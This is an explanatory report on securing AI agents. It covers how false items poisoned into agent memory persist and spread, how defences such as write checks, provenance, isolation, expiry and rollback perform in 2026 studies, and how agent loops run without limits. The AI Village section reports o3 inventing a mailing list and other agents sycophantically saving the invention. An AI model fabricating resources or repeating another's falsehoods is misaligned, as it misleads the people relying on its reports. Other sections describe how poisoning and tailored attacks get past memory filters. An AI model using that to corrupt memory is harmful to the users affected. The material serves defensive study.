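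OpenAI's o3 had already invented a budget for the venue. When the agents were ready to send invitations, o3 invented the list of 93 people and attributed it to an alumni group that was also fictitious. Sonnet created the empty file and named it "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title. During the four-day search, Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk.

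Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the episode took up more than eight hours of every agent's time, which is consistent with four days at two hours a day.

The accounts differ on how the false belief spread. Reid and colleagues stress the empty file, which they think carried the belief from agent to agent without any message. AI Digest puts more weight on what the agents told each other and then saved. The other agents tended to believe o3's inventions and write them into their own memories, which Tekofsky blames on "sycophantic agreement". Both routes probably played a part, but they need different controls. A provenance label on the file might have warned an agent that found it, but neither the label nor deleting the file would have changed the notes in the agents' separate memories.

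It is also unclear how long the false item lasted. AI Digest's timeline of the project, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, shows the agents searching for the list on day 63. A model wrote the summary on that page, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors. The page also reproduces a message from day 73, in which a staff member told the agents that one of them had probably made something up and "then you all recorded it to your memory". The message concerns lost responses to a sign-up form, so it may refer to a separate but related fabrication. If it refers to the same list, the false memory lasted at least ten days.

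The visitors' corrections may have failed because they arrived in the chat, while the agents kept rereading the false item in a file and in their memories. Reid and colleagues credit a human intervention with ending the search, but AI Digest reports that the agents gave up after four days and accepted that the list had never existed. AI Digest removed o3 from the Village after months of similar inventions, which prevented new ones from o3 but left the other agents' memories unchanged.

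A milder case from the same experiment involved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often misclicked while trying to sell merchandise. It recorded the misclicks in its memory as software faults and came to treat each new one as another fault. Tekofsky adds that its reports led other agents to doubt their own computers. Gemini's notes may have described only real events, but they explained them wrongly, and a check for made-up facts could easily miss that kind of error.

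The Village doesn't show how common such episodes are. Tekofsky describes it as proof that certain behaviour can happen and warns against generalising from it, because it runs only one copy of each model with one accumulated memory. The models of 2025 are also old now, and by the end of that year GPT-5.2 had not repeated o3's habit of inventing resources. But the problem also occurs outside the Village. *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on securing agents' memory, cites separate research in which shared state contaminated users' results without any adversary.

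### Who wrote it, who could see it and what removed it

| | Sleeper memory poisoning | AI recommendation poisoning | AI Village mailing list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the false item | The assistant or its memory program, prompted by planted text | The assistant, prompted by a company's link | o3 invented it, Sonnet created the file, and agents saved it to their own memories |
| How long it lasted | Into a new session; no length of time measured | Not measured | At least four days, possibly ten or more |
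| Who could have seen it | On the live sites, the user, in the list of saved memories | The user, in the assistant's settings | The agents, AI Digest's staff and visitors |
| What removed it | Nothing; the study did not test deletion | The user can delete it; no figures on how many did | The search stopped after human corrections; AI Digest describes no deletion |

In all three cases, the software that wrote the false item had permission to write. A rule on which agents may use the memory could have blocked the false items only by blocking genuine memories too. The insurer would need to know which agent saved an item and where its content came from. For the note about photographs, a useful provenance record would be "payout sub-agent, from an invoice sent by a repair firm", not just "payout sub-agent". A program could then stop any item that came from an invoice from changing the rules for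 a payment.

False memories could persist even when people could see them. The Village was the most open of the three, since anyone could read its agents' memories on its public website. People noticed the error, but the agents kept searching. Users of commercial assistants can also view their saved memories, but they have to think to look, and a line naming a company as a trusted source is not very alarming.

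A 30-day retention limit would not have saved the agents any time, because the search for the mailing list was over within days. It would work better against promotional entries, which are worth most to a company if they stay in memory for months, although another click on the same kind of link could add such an entry again.

Removal is harder when a false memory has been copied. If the payout sub-agent's note about photographs has also reached the shared store and the fraud checker's notes, the insurer has to delete it in all three places. The insurer can then check that the deletion worked by submitting an invented claim, without photographs, for that customer and seeing whether the payout sub-agent asks for them.

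## What memory controls achieve in tests

In 2026, researchers tested several controls that might stop a false item such as the insurer's note about photographs. Most of their evidence is about filters on what enters memory, and very little is about expiry or rollback.

### How each control works

- A write check examines each candidate item and refuses those that look unsafe. The check may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or a second language model, and it has to decide without knowing what tasks will come later.
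- A provenance label blocks nothing by itself. Other software has to use it, for example by ranking items from outsiders lower when the program retrieves memories.
- Separate memory gives each user or task its own store, so a false item from one customer's document can't reach another customer's claim.
- Sanitising cuts out the suspicious part of an item, such as an embedded instruction, and saves the rest.
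- Expiry deletes an item after a set time, or stops the program from retrieving it.
- Deletion removes a particular item that somebody has identified as false.
- Rollback restores the whole memory to a copy saved before the false item arrived.

Deletion and rollback only help once somebody has noticed a problem. The other controls can also act on items that nobody suspects.

### Filters on what enters memory

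*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering twelve defences on ten models. Its benchmark, published in July, has 1,227 cases. Each contains background memory, false content, and a later task with a correct answer and an answer the attacker wants.

The researchers ran every case with and without the false content. The corruption rate is the share of tasks in which the model gave the attacker's answer after the false content was submitted to memory. Clean accuracy is the share of tasks the model answered correctly without the false content.

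The cases come in three levels of difficulty. In a direct case, a single item is plainly harmful, such as a false new address for a payment system. In a split case, several items look harmless on their own but together lead to the wrong answer. In a triggered case, an item has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the preparation of a month-end report.

Without defences, the corruption rate across the ten models tested ranged from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for GPT-5. All ten are older than the six that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, but the newer models among the ten did no better than the older ones. The table gives averages across the ten.

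| Defence | All cases | Direct | Split | Triggered | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Ranking by source | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sanitising | 27.3% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 93.0% |
| Consistency check | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language-model judge | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Combined defence | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

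Sanitising more than halved the overall success rate, but triggered cases still succeeded 37% of the time. A triggered item may contain nothing that looks wrong when it arrives, so the sanitiser has little to remove. The combined defence, which uses the consistency check, the source ranking and a filter for unusual items, did best at every level.

Ranking by source is the only test of provenance in the table, and by itself achieved little. The program multiplies each item's relevance score by a trust weight (0.7 for items from users, 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for messages from other agents), then gives the model the three highest-scoring items. Pushing one item out of the top three can defeat a split attack, which needs several items there. A low weight doesn't help much against a direct attack, which needs only one, if nothing more relevant is competing for the place.

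Without defences, false items from tools and from other agents corrupted about 64% of tasks, compared with 61% for those from users. The difference was small, and for one of the ten models, false items from users corrupted more tasks. An insurer that filtered attachments but trusted what customers typed would therefore still face much of the risk.

### What the filters cost

These defences appear to reduce clean accuracy very little, as the last column of the table shows. Sanitising lowered it by only 1.4 points. But clean accuracy mostly measures whether an agent can still use its background memory, and the consistency check and the filter for unusual items let that memory in without examining it.

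The column doesn't show whether an agent can still use genuine updates, which Gao and colleagues tested separately. They refused every new item and gave the agent tasks that depended on a genuine update. The corruption rate fell to 3.7%, but the agent answered only 2.2% of the tasks correctly. They also set the adjustable thresholds to keep 85% of legitimate items in a calibration set. A filter that exactly meets that target loses about one legitimate item in seven, which for the insurer might be a customer's new address.

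The consistency check is especially hard on genuine updates. It compares a new item with trusted memories and computes a risk score:

$$r = \min(1,\ 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u).$$

Here $a$ is the overlap in wording with a trusted memory, $s$ measures whether details such as email addresses conflict, and $u$ measures whether the item uses words like "update" or "replace". The check refuses any item that scores above 0.58. Suppose a repair firm changes its email address and sends a notice about the update. If $s$ and $u$ are both 1, the score is already 0.55, and a 7% overlap in wording is enough for a refusal. A fraudster's notice in the same words would get the same score, so the check can't distinguish the two, and someone would have to phone the firm to find out which is real.

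Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, focused more on changing information. They simulated a working week of emails, meetings and calendar events, including moved deadlines and new contact details, and gave it to five memory agents running on four models. Without defences, the agents saved about 98% of the false items that arrived by email or calendar invitation, and acted on about 60%.

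The defence that Torres and colleagues propose has three levels of write check and an optional screen at retrieval. At the lowest level, a language model simply decides whether an item looks useful. At the middle level, the model scores the item's usefulness $u$, the reliability of its information $r$, its type $t$ and its origin $o$. Ordinary software then calculates

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1 - o),$$

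and admits the item if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1. From an untrusted sender, whose origin score is 0.2, it gets $V = 0.8$ and the software refuses it. From a client, with an origin score of 0.5, the same instruction gets $V = 0.5$ and can pass. A plain fact has a type score of 0, so $V$ is 0 whoever sent it. A stranger's false fact then needs only to look useful and reliable.

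The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist, and a second model looks for signs that the item has manipulated the first. With three of the four models, this level reduced the admission rate for false items to an average of 15%, but with the small Llama 3.1 8B the rate was still 77%. Adding the retrieval screen brought the rate of successful attacks below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. For the agent that Torres and colleagues describe in most detail, the defence made answers only slightly worse, moving them at most 0.04 further from the reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, and the researchers chose the weights by intuition.

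A judge model's confidence can also mislead. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave each item considered for memory a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 items, including genuine ones, which left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151. Of those, 54 were poisoned, and every one had a perfect score.

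Existing detectors for prompt injection (instructions hidden in outside content) also miss many memory attacks. Dash, Ge and colleagues tested four of them in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (June 2026). The best caught 68% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It caught 84% of those with detectable patterns, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those written as ordinary facts or records. Retraining on memory attacks modestly improved two of the detectors and made the best one slightly worse.

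### How much the memory system matters

The memory system behind all these filters may itself drop, rewrite or bury a false item. *MemoryDojo* measures that effect. A team from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft built 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 sessions of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. They placed one false instruction in one tool result, usually in the first session, and then let the agent continue its ordinary work.

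The researchers compared five open-source memory systems using the model GPT-5.6-Luna. The "tailored" column below shows the results after an automated process rewrote the false instruction to suit each system. For the last column, they first filled the memory with about 48 earlier conversations and mixed tasks from all four areas, so its lower figures have more than one cause.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the false item | Later tasks affected | Affected, tailored attack | Affected, after a long history |
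|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session, saved the original false instruction in only 61% of runs, while the other four systems saved it in at least 98%. Graphiti stores the full text of a session but gives the agent only short statements about how things are related, so an instruction can be stored without reaching the model. A-MEM keeps whole session notes and searches them, so it is much more likely to retrieve the instruction.

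Graphiti had the lowest rate for the tailored attack with all four models in the study. Letta's rate was 46% with GPT-5.6-Luna and 5% with GPT-5.4-mini, but the researchers had tuned the attack for Luna.

The trajectories also give a rough idea of what separate memory per task might achieve. When sessions from all four areas shared one memory, a false banking instruction, for example, could affect a travel task. Effects across areas occurred in four of the five systems, but less often than effects within the same area. Separate stores would have prevented only the effects across areas.

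### Useful memory and exposed memory

An agent that saves and recalls more is more helpful, but it also saves and recalls more of what an attacker sends. Dash and colleagues compared two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running on the same model. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save and inserts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw saves less and reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

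Attackers got a false item into Hermes's memory in 67% of attempts and into OpenClaw's in 34%. Once there, the item affected a later session 65% of the time in Hermes and 17% in OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

The researchers conclude that agents with freer memory are proportionally easier to poison. Their data supports half of this, because they measured how exposed each agent was but not how much better Hermes did its ordinary work. Two agents that differ in many ways are also weak evidence for a general rule.

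After the long history in *MemoryDojo*, the researchers asked each agent a question about an earlier conversation. A-MEM and Memora answered correctly most often, at 77% and 75%, and also had the highest rates of affected tasks. Letta and Mem0 answered about 65% correctly and had lower rates of affected tasks.

On the shorter trajectories, however, Graphiti had the lowest attack rate with the untailored instruction and the highest share of completed tasks, at 80%. Most of those tasks probably didn't depend on earlier sessions, so retrieving little from memory didn't hurt the agent's performance. The insurer's coverage checker may likewise not need persistent memory if it reads the policy afresh for every claim. Persistent memory would be more useful for the fraud checker, because a pattern of suspicious invoices only shows up across claims.

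### Why attack rates fall in a well-used memory

Many high attack rates come from tests in which memory starts nearly empty. Sunil and colleagues studied an assistant for hospital records whose memory all staff share. In the attack, an ordinary user tries to make the assistant return one patient's data under another patient's number. Against GPT-4o-mini, this succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory, but less than 7% of the time when memory already held six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 53% to zero.

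The assistant retrieved the three entries whose wording was closest to the question, and genuine entries about the patient displaced the false ones. When the researchers let it retrieve ten entries, the false ones were included again, and the attack's success rate rose to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Llama. They tested only one pair of patients and one question, with fifty wordings of the attack, so the mechanism is more informative than the exact percentages.

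The same effect was weaker in larger tests. Gao and colleagues increased the number of stored entries from 50 to 500 in two widely used memory systems. Corruption fell by 11 to 25 points, but clean accuracy also fell, by 1 to 8 points, because genuine entries became harder to retrieve too. At 500 entries, the corruption rate was still around 40% with one search method and about 21% with another.

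Many runs can also include an error even when few tasks go wrong. After the long history in *MemoryDojo*, 5.3% of later tasks went wrong with Memora, but 45% of Memora's runs had at least one task go wrong.

A memory that already holds genuine entries also doesn't offer much protection if the attacker writes the false item to match a likely request. The agents that Torres and colleagues attacked already held a week of emails and meetings, but with two of the four models, the agents retrieved the false item about 94% of the time. Genuine entries can crowd out a false one only if they cover the same subject. The insurer's agents will have plenty of entries on a customer of ten years and almost none on one who joined last week.

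In the hospital case, giving each user a separate memory store would have blocked the attack completely, because the attacker and the victims would not have shared a store. Sunil and colleagues treat sharing as necessary, since staff benefit from each other's earlier queries. Separate stores still wouldn't have protected a user whose own document contained the false item.

### Keeping raw text away from the main agent

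A program can keep outside text away from the agent that makes the decisions, rather than judge whether the text is safe. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) do this for the context window. In an ordinary agent, a hostile instruction from an early tool result stays in the context window at every later step. In their tests of four-step tasks with no defense, a hostile instruction succeeded 61% of the time when it was in the first tool result, 15% when it was in the second, and 0% when it was in the fourth.

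Suppose the insurer's payout sub-agent needs to read an invoice. Under AgentSys:

1. Before seeing the invoice, the payout sub-agent lists the fields it wants, such as invoice number, date and amount.
2. The program fetches the invoice and gives it to a temporary worker agent, along with the list. The worker doesn't see the original request or the rest of the conversation.
3. The worker fills in the fields and returns them as JSON, a structured data format. The raw invoice never enters the payout sub-agent's context.
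4. If the worker tries to use a tool that changes something, such as sending an email, another model checks whether this fits the original request. The checking model doesn't see the invoice either.
5. If it refuses, a sanitiser removes anything that reads like an instruction and the worker starts again, up to a fixed number of times.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office and banking tasks, this defence cut successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 30.7% to 0.8%. When nobody attacked it, the agent completed 64.4% of tasks, compared with 63.5% without the defence. On a second benchmark, 4.3% of attacks succeeded. Two other designs stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but agents using them completed only 30% and 6% of tasks.

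Wen and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. With isolation but no checking model or sanitiser, 2.2% of attacks succeeded, though the agent completed only 56.1% of tasks. With those two parts but no isolation, 8.6% of attacks succeeded. Sanitising every tool result, instead of only those that had led to a refused action, lowered the attack success rate to 0.2% but task completion to 50.9%.

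The program accepts any valid JSON, even if the worker returned fields that weren't requested, and a text field can still contain whatever the attacker wrote. If the insurer's program also rejected extra fields, it would block an invoice's note about photographs but still accept a false amount.

The benchmark figures cover attacks within a single task. To protect persistent memory as well, the insurer would have to let the memory program save only the returned fields, not the worker's raw material. That seems sensible, but the figures don't show how well it would work.

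### When a summary outlives the original

An expiry rule is harder to apply when software rewrites what it has stored. Suppose the payout sub-agent saves the false note about photographs on day 1, and the insurer deletes every item after 30 days. On day 20, the memory program condenses its notes on this customer into a summary, which includes the claim that photographs aren't needed.

The original note expires on day 31, as intended. But the summary is a new item with its own 30 days, so it lasts until day 50. If the customer files a claim on day 40, the payout sub-agent can still read the false statement that no photographs are needed. If the program writes a new summary from the old one every 20 days, the statement never expires. A customer's medical details would survive a 30-day deletion rule in the same way.

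One remedy is for a summary to inherit the earliest expiry date among its sources:

$$e_{\text{summary}} = \min(e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n).$$

The summary then expires on day 31, which also removes genuine information from notes written on day 19 that should have lasted until day 49. To keep that information, the program has to build a new summary on day 31 from the notes that are still valid. It can do so only if it has kept those notes and a list of which ones went into the summary. A system that discards notes after summarising them, to save space, can't rebuild the summary.

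Summaries can also erase the record of where a statement came from. The source ranking that Gao and colleagues tested gives a tool result a trust weight of 0.4 but a summary 0.9, even if the summary includes that tool result. Summarising a false statement from a tool can therefore more than double its weight. Giving a summary the lowest trust weight among its sources would prevent this, but a single outside document would then lower the rank of everything summarised with it.

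Deletion worked well when Gao and colleagues tested it. They removed the false items from the store, ran the retrieval again, and got the correct answer in 90% to 96% of the cases that had gone wrong. However, they knew exactly what to delete, and they treated multiple records produced by the same false item as a unit.

An insurer would rarely know this much. Later copies of false content were common in *MemoryDojo*, for example when an agent followed a false instruction and then saved a record of what it had done. Under the tailored attacks, 37% of the Graphiti sessions that retrieved false content got at least some of it from later copies, as did 63% of the A-MEM sessions.

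Rollback avoids the search for copies. If the insurer discovers the false note on day 25, it can restore the memory as it stood before day 1, which removes both the note and the summary. This also erases everything genuine that the agents learned in between, unless the insurer has a log of writes and can replay them without the false one. The restored copy may contain personal data that the insurer has since deleted, in which case the insurer has to delete it again. Rollback does not reverse payments already made because of the note.

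None of these six studies tested a rollback or compared retention periods. Gao and colleagues leave making old memories fade to future work. Sunil and colleagues built a system that lowers an entry's trust score as it ages, but their experiments barely tested this feature. One run stored nothing, and in the other every stored entry, poisoned or not, still had a perfect trust score when they simulated retrieval.

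*MemoryDojo* provides the closest evidence, though it counts sessions rather than days. On the mixed trajectories, the false instruction affected fewer tasks as sessions passed in four of the five systems. In Letta, which always keeps a block of core memory in context, the share of affected tasks stayed at about 15% more than 30 sessions later. An agent that handles 50 claims a day, one per session, runs 1,500 sessions in 30 days, so a false note could cause harm long before a 30-day expiry removed it.

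## Loops without a limit in 6,549 agent projects

An agent's loop normally ends when the model outputs a final answer, but some programs have nothing to stop the loop if that never happens. For *When Agents Do Not Stop* (July 2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for such loops. They confirmed 68 in 47 projects, about 0.7% of the projects searched.

### When a limit misses the loop

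Hou and colleagues call the failure an infinite agentic loop. The program has a path that can lead back to its start through a model call, a tool or another agent. Each pass costs money or adds to stored data, such as the message history. The path also lacks an effective bound, which is a limit that covers the whole repeating path and stops it whatever the model outputs.

These loops are called "infinite" because nothing in the code guarantees that they end. In a typical run, most of them probably stop after a pass or two, because the model produces the output the program checks for.

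A program can contain a limit and still loop forever. Suppose the insurer's coverage checker may take ten steps per run, and a second agent reviews its answer and sends it back if anything is missing. Each time the answer is sent back, the checker starts a new run with another ten steps. If the reviewer never accepts the answer, the two agents can continue indefinitely, even though the checker stays within its limit on every run. The insurer needs to cap the number of reviews or the total steps across all runs.

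An exit that depends on the model doesn't effectively bound a loop either. In bisheng, an open-source project, Hou and colleagues found code that keeps calling the model for as long as its output requests a tool. When the model requests a web search, for example, the program adds the request to the message history and calls the model again with the longer history. The code does contain a break command, which someone skimming the file could easily mistake for the exit, but it only ends a smaller loop inside the main one.

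Outsiders can sometimes keep such a loop going without changing the code. For example, a customer might attach a document that the insurer's software can't read, and an agent with unlimited retries would keep trying to read it indefinitely.

### Defaults in four frameworks

Most developers build on a framework that already provides the loop and some kind of limit. The documentation of four popular frameworks shows that the defaults differ a great deal.

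| Framework | What the limit counts | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Super-steps, in which several stages can run at once | 10,007 | The run ends with an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Model calls, each with the tool calls it leads to | 10 | The run ends with an error, or with a fallback answer the developer has written |
| CrewAI | Iterations by one agent on one task | 20 or 25 (the documentation disagrees) | The agent has to give its best answer |
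| AutoGen group chat | Turns, messages, tokens or seconds, as the developer chooses | None | The chat stops |

The same number therefore means different things in different frameworks. In LangGraph, stages that run in parallel share one super-step, so a program that runs ten stages at once can complete 250 stages in 25 super-steps.

LangGraph's default recursion limit used to be 25. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, it rose to 10,000 in version 1.0.6 and has been 10,007 since version 1.1.4. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* page still gives the default as 25. It also describes a setting that replaces any limit below 25 with another value, so a developer who chose 10 there would get a higher limit.

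A limit can also get lost between a developer's computer and the live system. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, a post on LangChain's forum, rkauf had raised the limit to 100, which worked locally, but the deployed program still stopped at 25. Losing the setting only made that limit too strict. With today's default, a developer who lost a limit of 50 in the same way could end up with one of 10,007.

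OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a hand-over to another agent in its kit as continuing the same loop, so two agents that keep handing a task to each other will reach the turn limit. But the limit applies to a single run. If the surrounding program catches the error and starts the run again, the count restarts, so unlimited retries allow unlimited turns. Developers can also switch the limit off, an option OpenAI added in version 0.16.0 of the Python kit. The default limit of ten turns comes from the documentation of the JavaScript version.

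CrewAI's *Agents* gives the iteration limit as 20 and its *Customizing Agents* gives it as 25, but the difference rarely matters. There is a bigger gap in the optional planning stage, where an agent revises its plan before starting the task. If a developer turns planning on without capping the attempts, the agent keeps trying until it is "ready". The iteration limit is for carrying out the task, so it may not cover planning.

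AutoGen is the only one of the four without a default limit. According to Microsoft's source code for AutoGen's round-robin group chat, a chat with no stopping condition runs indefinitely. Two of the three examples in that code stop only when an agent writes "TERMINATE", so whether they stop depends entirely on the model.

Developers can combine AutoGen's termination conditions with "or" or "and", which differ by one character in the code. Microsoft's *Termination* gives the example of a chat between a writer and a critic that stops after ten messages or when the critic approves, whichever comes first. If the developer joins the same conditions with "and", the chat can continue past ten messages until the critic approves, so the message cap no longer limits the chat's length.

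### How the detector works

An ordinary code checker can find a loop that a programmer has written out as a loop. It has more trouble with LangGraph, where a developer declares that stage A leads to stage B and stage B can lead back to A, and the framework does the repeating. Hou and colleagues built a detector, IAL-Scan, that takes this into account. It analyses the code without running it:

1. IAL-Scan reads each Python file and lists the loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored data, exits and limits.
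2. It adds the connections that exist only through the framework, such as hand-overs between agents and tools that the framework calls. It handles eight frameworks, including the four above.
3. It joins everything into a graph and looks for groups of points from which the program can return to where it was.
4. It drops cycles that no agent can reach or that do nothing costly, along with familiar harmless ones, such as code that reads a long list page by page.
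5. For each remaining cycle, it works out what decides whether to continue, which could be a counter, the model's output, a tool's result or an error. It then checks whether any limit covers the entire cycle.
6. A language model, GPT-5.5, looks at the relevant code and can remove a case, for example because it has found a finite limit. It can't add cases.

Steps 1 to 5 left 340 candidates in 264 projects. The language model cut these to 74, and two of the researchers then judged each one independently. They agreed on 94.6% and settled the rest by discussion. They found 68 real failures and six false alarms.

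All six false alarms involved real loops, but each had a limit set somewhere the detector didn't recognise. For instance, one program had a counter outside the loop, and another relied on a default of three iterations. An auditor reading the code by hand could make the same mistake.

Codex, a general coding agent, was a poor substitute. Using the same GPT-5.5 model on the 264 projects with candidates, it found 50 of the 68 failures. It raised 140 alerts, used more than 30 times as many tokens, and ran out of time or hit an error in 75 projects.

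### What the loops look like

| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Chat between agents | 14 | 13 |
| A workflow that returns to an earlier stage | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

The first three patterns account for 69% of the failures. Retries probably come first because they look harmless. A project called LiteRAG requests a plan from a model and tries again if it can't parse the answer. It also discards the error message, so someone watching the program might not know why it was taking so long.

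One of the repeated-tool-call failures is in a virtual assistant that the chipmaker NVIDIA publishes as a "blueprint" for other developers to build on. The assistant's code starts a loop with no end condition, gives the model its tools, and calls the model. If the output contains a tool call or text, the program returns it and the loop ends. If the output is empty, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, without counting the attempts.

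A model may occasionally return nothing, and retrying may well be enough. But if something in the conversation makes the output empty every time, the program will keep retrying, and each attempt makes the conversation longer. A few more lines of code would fix this by counting the attempts and returning an error after the third.

A framework's step limit may not catch a loop like this. LangGraph counts super-steps, and a stage is an ordinary function that can contain its own loop. If NVIDIA's loop ran inside one stage, it could call the model thousands of times without raising LangGraph's count.

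This may partly explain why 23 of the 68 failures are in LangGraph projects, even though LangGraph has a default limit and Hou and colleagues treat a framework's default limit as a valid bound. It isn't clear how many of the 23 involve loops inside a single stage. Some could be loops that LangGraph would stop after 10,007 super-steps.

AutoGen accounts for another 22 failures, which fits its lack of a default limit. But the figures don't show which frameworks are safer, because they don't include how many projects used each one.

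### How far to trust the 0.7%

The true share of projects with such a loop is probably higher. To look for missed cases, Hou and colleagues reviewed 239 places in the code that Codex or a simpler use of GPT-5.5 had flagged and IAL-Scan had not. Seven were real failures, so IAL-Scan had found 68 of the 75 known failures, or about 91%. However, the comparison covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate. Nobody checked the other 6,285 for missed failures.

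The language-model filter is another source of error. The researchers ran the whole analysis three times on the same code. Steps 1 to 5 produced the same 340 candidates each time, but the filter kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. It kept all 68 the first time only because the researchers had compiled the list of confirmed failures from that run. Three other models in the same role kept between 41 and 54. A company that used the detector before each release could therefore see a warning disappear even though nobody had fixed the code.

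The variation also weakens the study's evidence on which parts of the detector matter. For example, the detector found 60 of the 68 failures without the check on whether limits cover the cycle, and the complete version found the same number in its third run. The benefit of modelling the frameworks is much clearer, since alerts rose from 74 to 276 without it.

A company with only a few agent projects might do better without the filter. Most projects had no candidates, and the 340 found averaged little more than one for each project that had any, so an engineer could check a project's candidates by hand. Without the filter, the analysis took about four seconds per project and gave the same answer each time.

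The sample also limits the conclusions because it contains only public Python projects with at least one star on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Private company code may be better or worse, and the detector can't analyze other programming languages.

More importantly, IAL-Scan examines code, not running systems. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the 68 failures could run up large model bills, but didn't measure how often any of the loops had run away. A live system might have a timeout or spending cap that doesn't appear in the project's code. An agent can also waste days without any flaw of this kind. The AI Village agents made no progress while searching for a non-existent mailing list, and Hou and colleagues exclude that sort of failure because it isn't visible in the code.

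### What a long loop costs

The cost of a loop usually grows faster than the number of steps, because the program sends the model the whole history each time. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens, the small pieces of text in which models read and providers charge. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second, and so on. After $n$ steps, it has read

$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 1{,}000\,n(n+1)$$

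tokens in total. For 25 steps that is 650,000 tokens, and for 250 steps it is 62.75 million. Ten times as many steps cost almost a hundred times as much. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, the shorter run costs 65 cents and the longer one about 63 dollars. Discounts for text the provider has recently processed would lower both figures.

LangGraph's current default allows far more than this. Suppose each super-step makes one model call, the context window holds a million tokens, and the program trims the history to fit. The window fills up at step 500, and every later step reads a million tokens. By step 10,007 the model has read about 9.8 billion tokens, which costs roughly $9,800 at the same price. The limit is an effective bound because it stops the loop, but the insurer would probably want to be told about the problem earlier.

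If a program doesn't trim its history, the run may fail when the context window is full. That is a crude safeguard, and in this example it takes effect only after about $250 of spending. By default, CrewAI removes this safeguard by summarising the history when it gets too long and continuing the run. This is useful for long documents, but it also lets a runaway loop continue.

### Limits that stop useful work

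A low limit can stop tasks that really do need many steps. LangChain warns that a complex program may reach the limit without any fault, and advises developers to raise it when that happens. It also tells developers who didn't expect many steps to check for an accidental loop. A developer with a deadline may skip the check and just raise the limit, which makes the error go away for a while whether or not there is a loop.

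Cloudflare, which runs other companies' software on its servers, has moved in the same direction. In March 2026 it raised the limit in Workflows, its service for long multi-step programs, from 1,024 steps per run to 10,000 by default on its paid plan, and developers can set it as high as 25,000. According to Cloudflare's *Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance* (2026), complex jobs no longer need workflows that start other workflows. The old limit had evidently encouraged some developers to split their work this way. Because the limit applies to each run, a split job could exceed 1,024 steps in total, and no single count included them all.

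How much a low limit hurts depends on what happens when the agent reaches it. An error at step 25 may throw away 24 steps of good work. LangChain's older guide, *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, shows how to give the program a count of its remaining steps so it can return what it has before the cut-off. OpenAI's kit lets the developer write a fallback answer, such as a message that the agent couldn't finish and needs a narrower request.

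CrewAI makes an agent that reaches its limit give its best answer, which is convenient for a research summary but risky for a claims decision. If the insurer's coverage checker reaches its limit before reading the policy's exclusions, its best answer might be that the customer is covered. The payout sub-agent would receive that answer in the same form as a properly checked one. For a task like this, the insurer should prefer an error that sends the claim to a person, or at least a field in the hand-over that marks the check as incomplete.

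### Budgets in time and money

An organisation can also limit what it actually wants to save, which is usually money or time.

A time limit is simple to set, and CrewAI and AutoGen both offer one, though neither sets one by default. But elapsed time doesn't track spending very well, since an agent that waits ten minutes for a slow website spends almost nothing, while twenty agents working in parallel can spend a lot in one minute. AutoGen also checks its stopping conditions only after an agent has responded, so a five-minute limit won't necessarily interrupt a response already under way. A tool that hangs may need its own timeout.

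A token or money budget allows more steps when each step adds fewer tokens. At the price above, an agent with a five-dollar budget can take 70 steps if it adds 2,000 tokens per step, or 223 if it adds 200. A limit of 70 steps would stop an agent adding 200 tokens per step after it had spent about 50 cents. AutoGen has such a token limit, but it depends on the agents reporting how many tokens they use.

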